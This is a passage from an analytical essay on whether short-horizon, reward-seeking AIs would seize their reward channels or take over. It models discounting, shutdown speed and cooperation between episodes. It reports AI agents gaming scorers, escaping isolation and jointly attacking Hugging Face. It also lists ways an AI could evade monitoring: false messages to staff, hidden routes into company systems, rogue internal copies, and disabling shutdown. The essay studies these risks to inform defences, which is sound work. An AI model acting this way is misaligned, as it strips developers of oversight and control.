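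Protection also has a price that we can estimate. Suppose an AI controls its channel and receives 1 per step, but at each later step there is a probability d that people take the channel back for good. The present value of this unprotected channel is 1/(1−γ(1−d)). With full protection, the value is 1/(1−γ), so protection multiplies it by

1 + γd/(1−γ)

The table shows the result for d = 0.01. In the last column, the AI must work for some time without reward to build full protection, and nobody takes the channel back during that time.

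| γ | Value without protection | Value with full protection | Ratio | Longest worthwhile building time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.17 | 10 | 1.09 | 0 steps |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 100 | 1.99 | 68 steps |
| 0.999 | 91.0 | 1,000 | 10.99 | 2,395 steps |

An unprotected channel lasts about 100 steps on average. For γ = 0.9, almost all the discounted value comes from those first 100 steps, so the AI wouldn't give up even one step's reward to make its control permanent. For γ = 0.999, most of the value comes later, and the AI would give up reward for up to 2,395 steps to secure it. The time spent making control permanent is separate from the delay before the AI gains control.

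The length of each step also matters. If the chance that people take the channel back is 1 per cent an hour and each step lasts a second, d is about 0.000003. Full protection then increases the value by about 0.3 per cent, even with γ = 0.999. The calculation best supports the reply from impatience when people are slow to act and the AI's steps are short.

It also assumes that protecting the reward channel for a short time takes less effort than protecting it forever. If the easiest protection happens to be permanent, the AI gets the later security with no extra effort, and the ratio is no longer much use for predicting what it would do.

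### When an hour's protection has to be permanent

Suppose people would notice the seizure immediately and could always reverse it, and the AI has no way to hold them off temporarily. Then it can keep the channel for an hour only by permanently preventing them from intervening. At one step per second, an hour is 3,600 steps. The first hour contains 97 per cent of the value of controlling the channel forever if γ = 0.999, and practically all of it if γ is 0.9 or 0.99.

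Steep discounting therefore offers little protection in this case. The AI doesn't value permanence itself, but it would give up almost as much for the hour as for eternity, and it can get the hour only by taking permanent control. Discounting can't make a temporary method more attractive because none is available. A low γ can still protect people if the AI has to go without reward for a while before it gains control.

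The AI would have no reason to limit the harm afterwards either. Its defences could run without it, and giving them an end date would take effort that brings it no reward. Cohen observes that a long-term planner would gain nothing by building systems that freeze when they lose contact with it. The same is true of an impatient agent, in its case because it hardly cares what those systems do after its horizon ends.

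Cohen thinks that people would switch off any agent that did something visibly bad but stopped short of taking over the world, so anything less than takeover would be a poor plan for long-term reward. That argument is weaker for an agent that wants only an hour of reward. Such an agent might use a temporary method, such as reporting a fault in the monitoring system, sending the person on duty a false message, or choosing a time when nobody is watching. These are much easier than disempowering everyone, and being discovered later wouldn't matter to the agent.

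If people take time to respond, the AI can also compare permanent control with the reward it would get before they intervene. Suppose it can either seize the channel at once and keep it until they restore it, or try to stop them from ever intervening. Trying to stop them yields the maximum reward forever, starting immediately, if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. With one time step per second, the AI would prefer this attempt if its chance of success exceeded the figure in the table.

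| Time until people respond | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 65% | 10% | 1% |
| 10 minutes | almost 100% | 99.8% | 45% |
| 1 hour | almost 100% | almost 100% | 97% |

A faster human response can give an AI more reason to attempt a takeover. When people take an hour to respond, all three AIs would rather keep the hour of access than risk it on a takeover, unless the takeover was very likely to succeed. If people respond in ten seconds, such brief access is worth so little that even the least patient AI has a reason to disable them if its chance of success is better than about two in three, and at γ = 0.99 a one-in-ten chance is enough.

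Developers still have reasons to respond quickly. A ten-second response makes an attempt at permanent control less likely to succeed, and it reduces the damage an AI can do if it seizes control briefly. But a fast shutdown system that an AI can disable may be worse than a slow one, because it gives an AI that wants only a few minutes of reward a reason to attack the system. Developers who rely on an AI's impatience would therefore need to make their shutdown system hard to disable as well as fast.

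## How an agent with a short horizon could still take lasting control

Premise 4 of the reply from impatience is that nothing within the AI's short horizon requires lasting control. This is false if an agent can keep control of its reward channel for an hour only by permanently disabling everyone who might take it back. It might also be false if the AI's episode is long enough for a takeover, if short-term control has lasting side effects, or if agents in separate episodes help one another. Some of these possibilities depend on how real AI agents behave, and an attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 provides some evidence about that.

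### A long episode or a quick takeover

An agent that ignores any reward after the current episode gains from a takeover only if the takeover brings it reward before the episode ends, so the danger is greatest if the agent treats a whole deployment as one episode.

AI agents can already work for days without a person directing each step. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. One agent that coordinated many of the others joined on the morning of 9 July and was still handing out assignments on 11 July. The group sent its first message on the evening of 8 July and had spread through Hugging Face's infrastructure by early on 12 July, less than four days later. Disempowering humanity would be far harder than breaking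 into a company, but we can't assume that a week-long episode is too short for an AI to seize its own reward channel.

The AI's horizon depends on how long it believes its episode is. A deployed AI may receive no reward, and Redwood Research thinks it might then act as if it were still being trained in whatever way seems most likely given its past training. If all its training tasks took an hour, it might treat a month-long deployment as a series of hour-long episodes. Alternatively, it might conclude that nobody is training it any more and give more weight to its other motives, which could be better or worse than wanting reward.

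An agent with a short horizon might also have reason to seek control if the opportunity came sooner. Carlsmith describes a model trained in ten-minute episodes that cares about getting gold coins over the next six months but won't have an opportunity to escape or take over for at least a year. It isn't patient enough to scheme. Carlsmith adds that very fast AI progress could shorten the wait, which would give the same model a reason to scheme without making it more patient.

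Earlier AIs might even have done most of the preparation. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes AIs that do well only on work people can check, which eventually leaves their developers with little idea of what is happening in their own project. A later AI might then need only a few steps to take control. An agent discounts a reward only for the time it must wait itself, so the time its predecessors spent preparing doesn't reduce the value it places on taking control.

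Developers can respond by assigning smaller tasks. They could ask many separate agents to each improve a small part of the training process, with a small share of the budget, instead of asking one AI to advance the frontier of AI capabilities. Redwood Research expects the agents to collaborate less well as a result, much as bureaucracy makes large organisations less efficient. The method also depends on the agents treating their tasks as separate episodes.

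### Control that outlasts its purpose

An AI could take control for a short-term purpose, and the effects could last. Suppose it wants to finish a task without anyone watching, so it starts a copy of itself on the company's computers, outside the monitoring system. Redwood Research calls this a rogue internal deployment and thinks even AIs with modest goals might start one. The copy could then think for a long time without supervision, which might lead it to goals the original AI didn't have. People will eventually find out about the copy unless something stops them, so it may soon have a reason to weaken their control further.

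Redwood Research uses "ratchet" for a takeover that begins with an AI occasionally subverting its developers' control to get a little more of what it wants. No single step requires a long horizon. Suppose an AI works in one-day episodes and has a 2 per cent chance each day of opening a hidden route into the company's systems. If nobody closes these routes, there will be about seven after a year, and an AI with longer-term aims could use them all.

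However, if staff have a 5 per cent chance per day of finding and closing each route, the average number of open routes levels off at about 0.4. An impatient AI has little reason to stop staff from closing a route unless it is using that route at the time, whereas a patient AI would try to protect its routes for later. Regular clean-up should therefore work better against impatient AIs, as long as staff close the routes before anything else uses them.

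Carlsmith also warns against assuming that an agent will seek power whenever power would be useful. Most people would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars, but few try to start a billion-dollar company. Similarly, an AI that wants one high score might take lasting control if doing so required almost no work or risk, but not if it required much of either. Redwood Research is also somewhat sceptical that such an unambitious goal would lead an AI to take over the whole world, but it says a sufficiently capable AI might still find force more reliable than waiting for unpredictable people to give it what it wants.

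### Punishment that comes too late

A penalty deters an agent only if the agent cares about what happens when the penalty arrives. Suppose honest work scores 0.5 and undetected cheating scores 1. People notice 10 per cent of cheating before the score becomes final, and score it 0. By the next episode they have noticed 95 per cent of it, and they permanently shut down any AI they have caught. An agent that cares only about the current episode expects 0.9 from cheating, so it cheats. An agent that cares equally about this episode and the next nine expects 5 from working honestly throughout, but only about 1.1 from cheating once and working honestly afterwards.

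To deter the episode-bounded agent, people would have to detect more than half of all cheating before the score becomes final. The required detection rate rises as the expected reward for honest work falls. An AI that is about to fail its task has no reward left to lose in that episode, so even a small chance of cheating successfully is attractive. Redwood Research expects some brazen attempts at cheating from AIs trying to rescue a failing task.

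If developers discover the AI's cheating a week later and train against it, they can make cheating less common, even though the threat of this training didn't deter the original act. But this doesn't help if the first attempt does irreversible damage. The training also penalises the AI for consequences a week away, which could lengthen the horizon that developers want to keep short.

### Rewards of any size

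The earlier calculations assumed a maximum reward of 1 per step. If an AI controls the program that calculates its reward, it might be able to write a much larger number, and for any fixed discount, a large enough number would outweigh it.

In the earlier model, an AI tries to seize the channel when pγᵏR > r. If its chance of success, p, is 0.9 and obeying gives a reward of r = 0.8, the longest delay it would accept depends on R, the reward per step after success, as follows. The last two rows set R to the largest numbers that two common computer formats can store, about 3.4 × 10³⁸ in 32 bits and 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ in 64 bits.

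| Largest possible reward per step | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 step | 11 steps | 117 steps |
| 100 | 44 steps | 469 steps | 4,720 steps |
| 32-bit maximum | 843 steps | 8,839 steps | 88,796 steps |
| 64-bit maximum | 6,737 steps | 70,634 steps | 709,545 steps |

The 64-bit maximum is a limit of the number format, and an AI could exceed it by using more memory. Each extra bit doubles the largest whole number the memory can hold, so an AI that added one bit per step could double its reward at every step. With γ = 0.9, the present value of each step's reward would be 1.8 times that of the step before. The far future would matter more to this AI than the present, despite its steep discounting, so it would have a lasting reason to acquire memory. The same is true for any γ above 0.5.

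A hard limit on the horizon avoids this problem, because an episode-bounded agent gives no weight to reward after its episode, however large. Within the episode, though, very large rewards would make it reckless. A one-in-a-billion chance of a reward of ten billion has an expected value of 10, more than it could get from honest work that yields at most 1.

If the reward has a cap, the first row of the table applies again and a reckless gamble is worth no more than its chance of success. But if the AI can rewrite the program that computes the reward, the cap has to be part of what the AI values, since otherwise it could remove the cap to get a higher number. Redwood Research gives a reason why the AI might value reward only up to a cap. When training limits how much each update can change an action's probability, typically to about 20 per cent, raising the return further eventually stops adding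 to the reinforcement. An AI trained this way might care about return only up to a limit, or care less and less about each further increase. This is only a possibility, but the objection from huge rewards also depends on an untested assumption that an AI trained on ordinary scores would want astronomically large ones.

### Cooperation between episodes

A single episode may be too short for a takeover, but many agents could each do part of the work. The button in *Open Problems with Myopia* illustrates this cooperation on a small scale. Pressing it gives a reward of 1 now and −10 in the next episode. According to the essay, an agent would gain 9 by agreeing to refrain from pressing if and only if its predecessor refrained, since it would avoid the −10 and give up only the 1.

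The predecessor has already acted, so they can't negotiate. But if an agent knows that its predecessor reasoned just as it does, it can treat its own decision as evidence of what the predecessor did. The essay calls this superrationality. Let a be the probability that the predecessor pressed the button if this agent presses it, and b the probability that the predecessor pressed if this agent refrains. Pressing is worth 1 − 10a and refraining is worth −10b, so a superrational agent refrains when

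a − b > 0.1

The connection between the two decisions can therefore be weak. An agent that follows causal decision theory, which considers only what a choice would cause, presses the button regardless. It cannot change its predecessor's choice, so pressing always adds 1 to its reward.

There are good reasons to doubt that even superrational agents would keep to the deal. The first agent has no predecessor, so it gains nothing by refraining. If the agents know their positions, the second can predict that the first pressed the button, so it has no reason to refrain either, and the same reasoning applies to every later agent. An agent that has already received the −10 knows what its predecessor did, so its own choice gives it no more evidence about that.

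The deal could survive if agents don't know which step they are at, and this uncertainty can make an agent refrain from pressing the button even without superrational reasoning. In another version of the example, pressing the button gives −10 to every agent after step 1,000. An agent that thinks there is more than a 10 per cent chance that it is past step 1,000 should refrain, since it may receive the penalty itself.

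Training may also discourage cooperation. A commenter on the essay argues that policy-gradient training reinforces individual actions, so it teaches reward-seeking agents to defect in such situations if they meet similar ones in training. Selection among whole policies could instead favour agents that help one another. Training may not reliably prevent cooperation, since a few Q-learning agents in experiments by Krueger and colleagues learned to give up reward to benefit the next day's agent.

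In a joint takeover, the helpers would also have to trust whoever ended up controlling the reward channel to reward them. Redwood Research compares this to Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver will take a stranded traveller to town in return for payment on arrival. Once in town, a selfish traveller has no reason to pay, so a driver who foresees this won't stop. Redwood Research thinks that, in theory, reinforcement learning favours agents that wouldn't reward past help. But an AI with full control of the reward system would give up almost nothing by rewarding its helpers, so even a slight regard for them might be enough.

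The helpers also have a reason to leave the work to others. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 0.8 for obeying and will get 1 if a takeover succeeds, whether or not it helps. If its help would raise the chance of success from 50 to 51 per cent, helping would add only 0.002 to its expected reward. A 5 per cent risk of getting caught and losing its ordinary reward would subtract about 0.04. Those in control could try to reward each agent according to its contribution, but they might judge the contributions badly.

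Developers can use this selfishness by having one copy of an AI monitor another. A monitor that earns reward for accurate reports has no obvious reason to protect the other copy. Redwood Research expects this to work better against reward-seekers than against schemers, who share a long-term goal. It could fail if attacks were too subtle for people to recognise even after careful inspection, because the monitor would then expect no reward for reporting them. The other copy might also persuade the monitor to expect a reward after the takeover.

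All these obstacles assume that each agent cares only about its own reward. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* suggests that a model might instead pursue reward for every instance that shares its weights, at least early in reinforcement learning. The text models first learn from often treats an AI as a single individual with one name, and developers may encourage this by training a consistent personality. Instances with this shared goal wouldn't need a deal to cooperate, so short episodes would offer much less protection.

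### Payment after the fact

The most speculative objection to premise 4 is that an AI could be rewarded retroactively for helping with a takeover. Redwood Research adds that nobody would need to promise this reward in advance, because providing it would take very few resources for whoever ends up in power. An AI might also suspect that it is in a simulation run by a future AI that rewards it for helping with a takeover. In that case, the reward could arrive within the current episode.

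A very short horizon in calendar time would rule out rewards given years later, but not rewards given inside a simulation. The main difficulty with both ideas is that many possible powers could offer rewards for opposite actions, including the developers, who can make their promises openly. An AI would need some reason to think that a takeover's supporters were more likely to reward it, and nobody knows how a trained AI would estimate such chances.

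### What the Hugging Face attack shows about motives

OpenAI was testing the agents on hacking tasks, some of them accidentally impossible, when they attacked Hugging Face. It had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and around 700 joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the automated scorer worked. The agents already had a way to produce the answers, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check their method.

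In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) reports that the agents' reasoning most often gave learning how to trick or tamper with the scorer as the motive for joining. Some agents hoped to find solutions to their tasks or obtain shared resources. They rarely seemed to want to deceive people.

This is evidence that AI agents will go far outside their assigned task to get a passing score, which is close to the behaviour people fear from reward-motivated AI. It doesn't show that the agents valued reward for its own sake. They might have acted from a strong habit of completing whatever task they had, or wanted a good score for some further purpose. OpenAI's definition of reward-seeking covers both an AI that values a grader's approval in itself and one that pursues approval to protect another objective. The investigation also didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether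 it was part of a wider pattern.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tests more directly whether a model's behaviour depends on what it thinks graders reward. The researchers took versions of o3, an older OpenAI model, from early and late in a reinforcement learning run without safety training, and trained each version on invented documents. One set of documents described a grader that rewards completing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences. The researchers then measured how often the model broke an explicit promise to be honest in order to complete a coding task.

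The late version broke its promise 87 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards task completion, and 9 per cent if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. In the early version, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate. The late version therefore seems to have responded more to what the grader rewards than to what the company's leaders wanted. This supports the idea that training can produce reward-seeking, but the experiment didn't test whether the model would give up reward now for more reward later.

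The attack also provides a little more evidence about horizons. Some of the agents' projects continued after the agents that began them had stopped running. Wijk and colleagues found agents that risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, including some that arranged for information to reach the others after their own runs had ended. If each run was a separate episode, an agent that cared only about reward in its own episode would have had no reason to do this. Cotra writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the agents often helped their peers even when this didn't particularly benefit their own tasks, and that they didn't free-ride.

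But many of these sacrifices may have been small. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left, and told at least one that it already had no chance of a valid score. Such an agent needs only a slight wish to help. A few agents also traded favours directly. The attack is therefore better evidence that we can't rely on agents to be selfish than that they have long horizons. If a slight wish to help is enough to get hundreds of agents to cooperate, the theoretical obstacles to a joint takeover offer less protection than they seemed to.

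The agents also showed little sign of wanting control to last beyond the evaluation. Most of the important coordinators stopped running early on 12 July, probably because of an outside cause, and activity fell sharply. When Hugging Face cut off access the next day, some of the remaining agents noticed and decided to wait. Cotra writes that the agents weren't trying very hard to hide or to plan for the long term, although she thinks they easily could have if they had been trying to fool human investigators. She personally considers the incident more than halfway from the reward hacking of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. However, OpenAI reports that agents compromised more of its own infrastructure after 13 July, outside the period the investigators studied.

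### Early grabs as a warning

An impatient AI may give developers an early warning, which partly makes up for these problems. Suppose an AI has a 10 per cent chance of seizing its reward channel now and will have a 90 per cent chance in 1,000 steps. Obeying earns a reward of 0.05 per step, success earns 1 per step from then on, and failure ends all reward. With γ = 0.99, the later opportunity has almost no weight, so the AI does better to try now, and developers will probably see it fail. With γ = 0.999, waiting is worth more than three times as much as trying now, so the AI will give no warning until it is likely to succeed.

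This advantage shrinks if the reward for obeying is high. If the same impatient AI received 0.8 per step for obeying, it wouldn't try to take control until its chance of success was above 80 per cent. Rewarding an AI for obeying makes attempts less common, but it also makes the first attempt more likely to succeed. Developers could look for earlier signs by testing the AI on tasks where honest work brings almost no reward. The agents in the Hugging Face attack were in roughly this situation, since many of those that looked for ways to cheat had impossible tasks.

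Redwood Research adds that developers could keep their best methods of judging the AI's work out of training and use them only for tests. If the AI did well by the training measures but badly by the better ones, that would be evidence that it was exploiting its reward. Developers could also study earlier models, or deliberately train models to seek reward and see how they behave. None of this would prove that an AI values reward for its own sake, because a schemer might exploit its reward in training too.

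To prevent harm, a warning also has to change what developers do. Redwood Research thinks the misbehaviour may never look bad enough to make them stop, and notes that current models already show some of it. According to OpenAI, its agents began using unsanctioned message boards in training in May 2026, but this early sign didn't prevent the attack about two months later.

Developers in a race may feel pressure to train against such signs, because the alternatives are to use a visibly misaligned AI or fall behind. This training could teach an AI to wait, but it also favours any AI that does well in training and looks harmless when developers inspect it. One such AI is what Redwood Research calls an influence-seeker, which wants to keep shaping how the model behaves and will give up reward now to avoid removal.

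## Whether training gives a model the horizon of its reward

Premise 2 of the reply from impatience is that the AI gives later reward little or no weight. Developers can't write such a preference directly into a large neural network. They can only choose which rewards count when training reinforces an action, and see what sort of model they get. For language models, they usually count all the reward in an episode equally and ignore any reward after it. A model that took on the horizon of its training would therefore be episode-bounded, but there are several reasons it might not.

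### What the discount factor does in training

The discount factor γ is a setting of the learning algorithm, much like the size of each update. Basic policy-gradient training uses it in only one place:

1. The model works through an episode, picking each action with the probability that its policy gives it.
2. The algorithm uses γ to work out the return on each action, Gₜ.
3. The algorithm changes the model's weights to make each action more likely, in proportion to its return.

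As a formula, the update is

θ ← θ + α × Σₜ Gₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

where θ stands for the model's weights and α for the size of the update. π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the model gave to action aₜ in situation sₜ, and ∇ log π is the change in the weights that raises this probability fastest. Suppose an episode has three actions, and the only reward is a 1 that arrives with the third.

| γ | Credit for action 1 | Credit for action 2 | Credit for action 3 |
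|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

γ affects how strongly training reinforces each action. The network never receives γ as an input, and the finished model runs without it. A model trained with γ = 0.5 might come to halve the value it places on a reward for each step of delay, or it might only learn which actions to take, without any preference about time.

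The setting still strongly affects what the model learns to do. With γ = 0, training gives no credit to the first two actions in the example, so the model would have trouble learning a plan whose reward comes at the end. But this only limits the plans that training teaches, and a capable model might work out such a plan for itself.

### One reward for the whole episode

The usual method for training language-model agents is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions* and other recent papers build on it, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as rapidly becoming the standard. The model makes several complete attempts at the same task, and each attempt i gets a single reward rᵢ. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each attempt:

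Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of eight attempts succeed with a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. The successful attempts have an advantage of about 1.73 and the failed ones about −0.58. Training makes every token in the successful attempts more likely and every token in the failed ones less likely, and the advantage is the same for the first token of an attempt as for the last.

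Several papers describe this arrangement. *StraTA* (2026), on training agents for long tasks, sets γ = 1 because the environment usually gives a reward only at the end. *Self-Credit* (2026) gives each whole attempt a reward of 0 or 1 and applies the same advantage to every token the model generated. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) compares rules for scoring travel plans, but computes one advantage per attempt.

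Steep discounting would work badly here because the attempts have become very long. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of how training assigns credit in language models, gives typical lengths for each period. The last column of the table shows how much credit the first token would get for a final reward of 1 if training used γ = 0.999 per token.

| Kind of training | Typical episode | Credit for the first token at γ = 0.999 |
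|---|---|---|
| Human feedback on chatbot replies, 2022–2023 | about 500 tokens | 0.61 |
| Reasoning, 2023–2025 | 500 to more than 30,000 tokens | 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ at 30,000 |
| Agents, since 2024 | 10 to more than 100 turns, often 100,000 to 500,000 tokens | 6 × 10⁻²¹⁸ at 500,000 |

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, averaged about 23,000 tokens per problem on a mathematics competition. In one set-up for training software agents, an attempt took about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. These attempts take fairly little time. At 50 tokens a second, a model would produce even 500,000 tokens in less than three hours, not counting the time its tools take to run. Some deployed agents, however, already work for days.

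Zhang points out that uniform credit gives one wrong tool call at turn 3 the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it, and the survey covers 56 methods that try to assign credit more accurately. One of them, GiGPO, uses discounting. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that GiGPO finds situations that occur in several attempts and compares the discounted returns of the actions taken there. If methods that discount became standard, training might give less weight to later reward within an episode. But by Zhang's definition all 56 methods redistribute credit for an outcome among the actions that led to it, so they don't by themselves make training account for reward beyond the episode.

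The final model may also be trained only indirectly on the reward. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using GRPO to train separate experts in areas such as mathematics, coding and agent tasks, then training a single model to match the experts' output. That model could copy the experts' behaviour without copying whatever preferences produced it.

The strongest figures for the reply from impatience assume an AI that discounts steeply. An AI with γ = 0.9 would give up almost nothing now for control of its reward channel 1,000 steps later. Standard language-model training gives no reason to expect such steep discounting. It gives an action at the start of a 500,000-token episode full credit for the reward at the end, so a model that picked up its horizon from this training would be patient within the episode. The reply would then have to rely on the model not caring about what happens after the episode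 ends.

### The case for a short horizon

Many machine learning researchers would expect a model to have no interest in what happens after the incentivized episode, the period whose consequences training responds to, since nothing later affects its reward. Carlsmith gives two reasons to agree. Training updates don't directly push a model to care about what happens after the episode, and they penalise such a concern whenever it reduces reward. Suppose a model has five minutes to solve a mathematics problem, and it wants somebody to solve it eventually. If it spends the five minutes writing to ask the world for a solution within the next century, it gets no reward, and training makes this behaviour less likely.

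Developers can add to this pressure. If a model has learned to want gold coins over all time, they can offer it a choice between coins in this episode and more coins later, and train against waiting. Carlsmith thinks this could work well as long as the model lacks situational awareness, which means knowing that it is an AI in training and how the training works. A model with this knowledge could take the coins now to hide what it wants.

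However, the pressure is only as strong as the conflict between present and later reward. Two models might both try to maximise reward in the episode, with one also using later reward to break ties. If no training task makes the second model give up reward for its longer-term interest, both models get the same reward and training doesn't favour either. GRPO may even help preserve the difference. The version in *The Hitchhiker's Guide* subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which tends to keep the model as it was where reward doesn't favour a change. Any interest in the distant future that the model had picked up from human writing could therefore survive.

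That only weakly supports a strict version of premise 2, in which the AI gives later reward no weight at all. It better supports a looser version, in which the AI won't give up much reward now for reward later, at least in situations like those in its training.

### How a goal could outlast the episode

Carlsmith distinguishes two ways a model could come to care about what happens after the episode. The goal could appear because it helps the model do well in training, or for some other reason.

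In one, the goal appears for other reasons. A model that learns to collect gold coins might want them over all time before it knows that other episodes exist. Or an AI that does science might already understand its training and then come to want to understand as much of the universe as it can. In both cases, the model could later realise that doing well in training is the best way to protect its goal. Carlsmith's basic reason for expecting such goals is that goals don't come with time limits by default, so a model that wants to solve a problem need not stop wanting to when a five-minute episode ends.

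A goal might also lose its time limit when a model reflects on its jumble of habits and impulses and decides what it "really wants". Some people have come to care about the very distant future in this way. Carlsmith gives this comparison little weight, because many people never reflect so systematically and many who do still choose short-term goals.

In the other, training lengthens the horizon because this raises reward. Suppose a model wants to satisfy its curiosity within the episode, which sometimes lowers its reward. If it instead cared about satisfying its curiosity over a much longer period, it might behave perfectly in training so that it could pursue its curiosity later. This would raise its reward, so training would favour the longer horizon.

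Training may have difficulty giving a model a long-term goal, because it changes the model in tiny steps and each step would have to increase reward. Making a model curious over a slightly longer period might not increase reward if the model still couldn't escape further training within that period. Carlsmith compares this to adjusting the synapses of a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family. No tiny adjustment seems likely to make him devote himself to the distant future. But Carlsmith doesn't rule out that small steps could produce a long-term goal, because intuitions about what they can achieve are unreliable. Some people, for example, wrongly thought that eyes couldn't evolve. The change would also be easier if some part of the model already had a long-term goal, since training could then gradually give that part more influence.

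This second mechanism has little effect on an AI that already values only reward, because a longer horizon would not earn it more reward in training. It is already trying to get as much as it can. The mechanism is a bigger problem for premise 1 than for premise 2, since it could turn an AI with some other goal into a schemer.

*Non-myopia stories*, an essay that collects arguments about why an AI might care about more than its current episode, lists more routes. Its running example is an AI that developers reward at the end of each day for the stamps it collected that day. The last column below describes what each route would mean for an AI that values only reward.

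| Route | How it could affect the stamp collector | An AI that values only reward |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating people | It plays a character who has long-term plans | The character would bring goals other than reward |
| Simplicity | "Maximise stamps" is simpler than "maximise stamps until 11:59 pm" | Could lengthen its horizon |
| Selection among learners | Every 50 days, developers replace the worst 50 of 100 collectors with copies of the best 50 | Could lengthen its horizon |
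| Trade | Somebody gives it stamps today if it makes sure they get paid tomorrow | Could act for the future with the same short horizon |
| Reward for predicted effects | A person scores its work by guessing the long-term results | Would plan far ahead to get reward now |
| Deceptive alignment | It wants only blue stamps, but a longer horizon leads it to collect every colour until training ends | No gain in training |

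A commenter on the essay considers simplicity the most likely route, followed by selection among learners and reward for predicted effects, with trade between AIs that don't communicate the least likely. The essay's author finds this order reasonable. Training may discourage such trade, but only until training ends.

How much simplicity favours a long horizon depends on what the AI takes reward to be. "Get as much reward as possible" has no time limit, and adding one makes the goal more complicated. But an AI that has only received a score for each task may learn to want a high score on its current task. That goal is about as simple, and it ends when the task does, so it needs no explicit time limit. Training with a single reward per episode seems to fit the second goal at least as well as the first, so I don't think we can tell from simplicity which horizon the AI will learn.

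Another commenter doubts that this training would produce a stamp maximiser, and expects it to produce a model that repeats the kinds of behaviour that led to stamps in the past. Such a model might have no discount factor, because it isn't weighing present reward against later reward. Someone else in the discussion replies that a model able to plan will outperform one that has to wait for training to correct it, so training should favour planners. The two sides also disagree about whether accurate planning is feasible outside simple settings. If the sceptic is right, both the worry about reward-motivated AI and the reply based on discounting are about a kind of agent that training is less likely to produce.

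### Hidden incentives across episodes

The selection route has some experimental support. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied learners that can improve their results by changing the situations they will face later. For instance, a news recommender could become more accurate by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if the learner doesn't act on it, and they asked which training methods keep this kind of incentive hidden.

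In their main test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action. Cooperating lowers its reward by 1/2 now but raises its reward at the next step by 1.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected at the last step | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated at the last step | 1/2 | 0 |

An agent that always defects gets −1/2 per step after the first, while one that always cooperates gets 0. But defecting gives the agent 1/2 more at the present step than cooperating would, whatever it did on the previous step. The agents couldn't observe their previous action, and the researchers set the discount factor γ to 0, so an agent that followed its training signal should defect.

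Agents trained with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, almost always learned to defect. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, in which many learners train in parallel and an outer procedure regularly replaces the worst 20 per cent with copies of the best 20 per cent. With the same rewards and γ, the agents now often learned to cooperate, especially in large populations and when the outer procedure ran frequently.

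Cooperation did not depend on the outer procedure measuring results over a longer period. The procedure compared learners only by their reward at the most recent step, and cooperation appeared even when it ran after every step. This happened because a learner that usually cooperates probably also cooperated at the previous step, so its latest reward is probably 0, while a learner that usually defects probably gets −1/2. The outer procedure therefore copies the cooperators, although each of them would have got more at the latest step by defecting.

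A longer horizon can have the same effect by itself. When the researchers replaced population-based training with an outer loop that summed reward across steps, cooperation appeared only if the loop counted more than one step.

Some of the Q-learning agents mentioned earlier cooperated without any outer procedure. With γ = 0, Q-learning keeps an estimate of the immediate reward from each action and usually picks the action with the higher estimate. If the previous action were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, defecting would earn 0 on average and cooperating −1/2, so the agent would learn to defect. But an agent tends to repeat its previous action, so while it is cooperating, cooperation keeps earning 0. If it switches to defection, it earns 1/2 once and then −1/2 each time it defects again, so its estimate for defection soon falls. In the runs where Krueger and colleagues saw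 lasting cooperation, the two estimates stayed close.

The researchers also tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that the benefit of cooperating goes to a different learner. It reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without the outer procedure, though with ten learners and an outer step after every inner step, agents still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. Context swapping was much less effective in a simulated news service. There, population-based training made the recommender more accurate sooner but also changed readers' interests faster and further. It caused larger changes than ordinary training did at the same accuracy, but only above 60 per cent accuracy.

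These learners were tiny. The policy in the prisoner's dilemma was a single number, so "caring about the future" can only mean "cooperating often". The experiments show that setting γ = 0 in the algorithm doesn't guarantee behaviour that ignores the future, but not that a learner came to value later reward.

REINFORCE without an outer procedure passed the test, and it is the closest comparison for language models because GRPO is also a policy-gradient method. GRPO's comparison of attempts at the same task should help further. If an earlier model left notes that increased the reward of every attempt in the group by 0.2, the group's average would also rise by 0.2 and no attempt's advantage would change. This protection could fail if each attempt came with its own notes from earlier episodes. If some notes contained both useful advice and a request to leave advice for the next agent, attempts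 with those notes would succeed more often, and training would reinforce everything the model did in them, including leaving advice.

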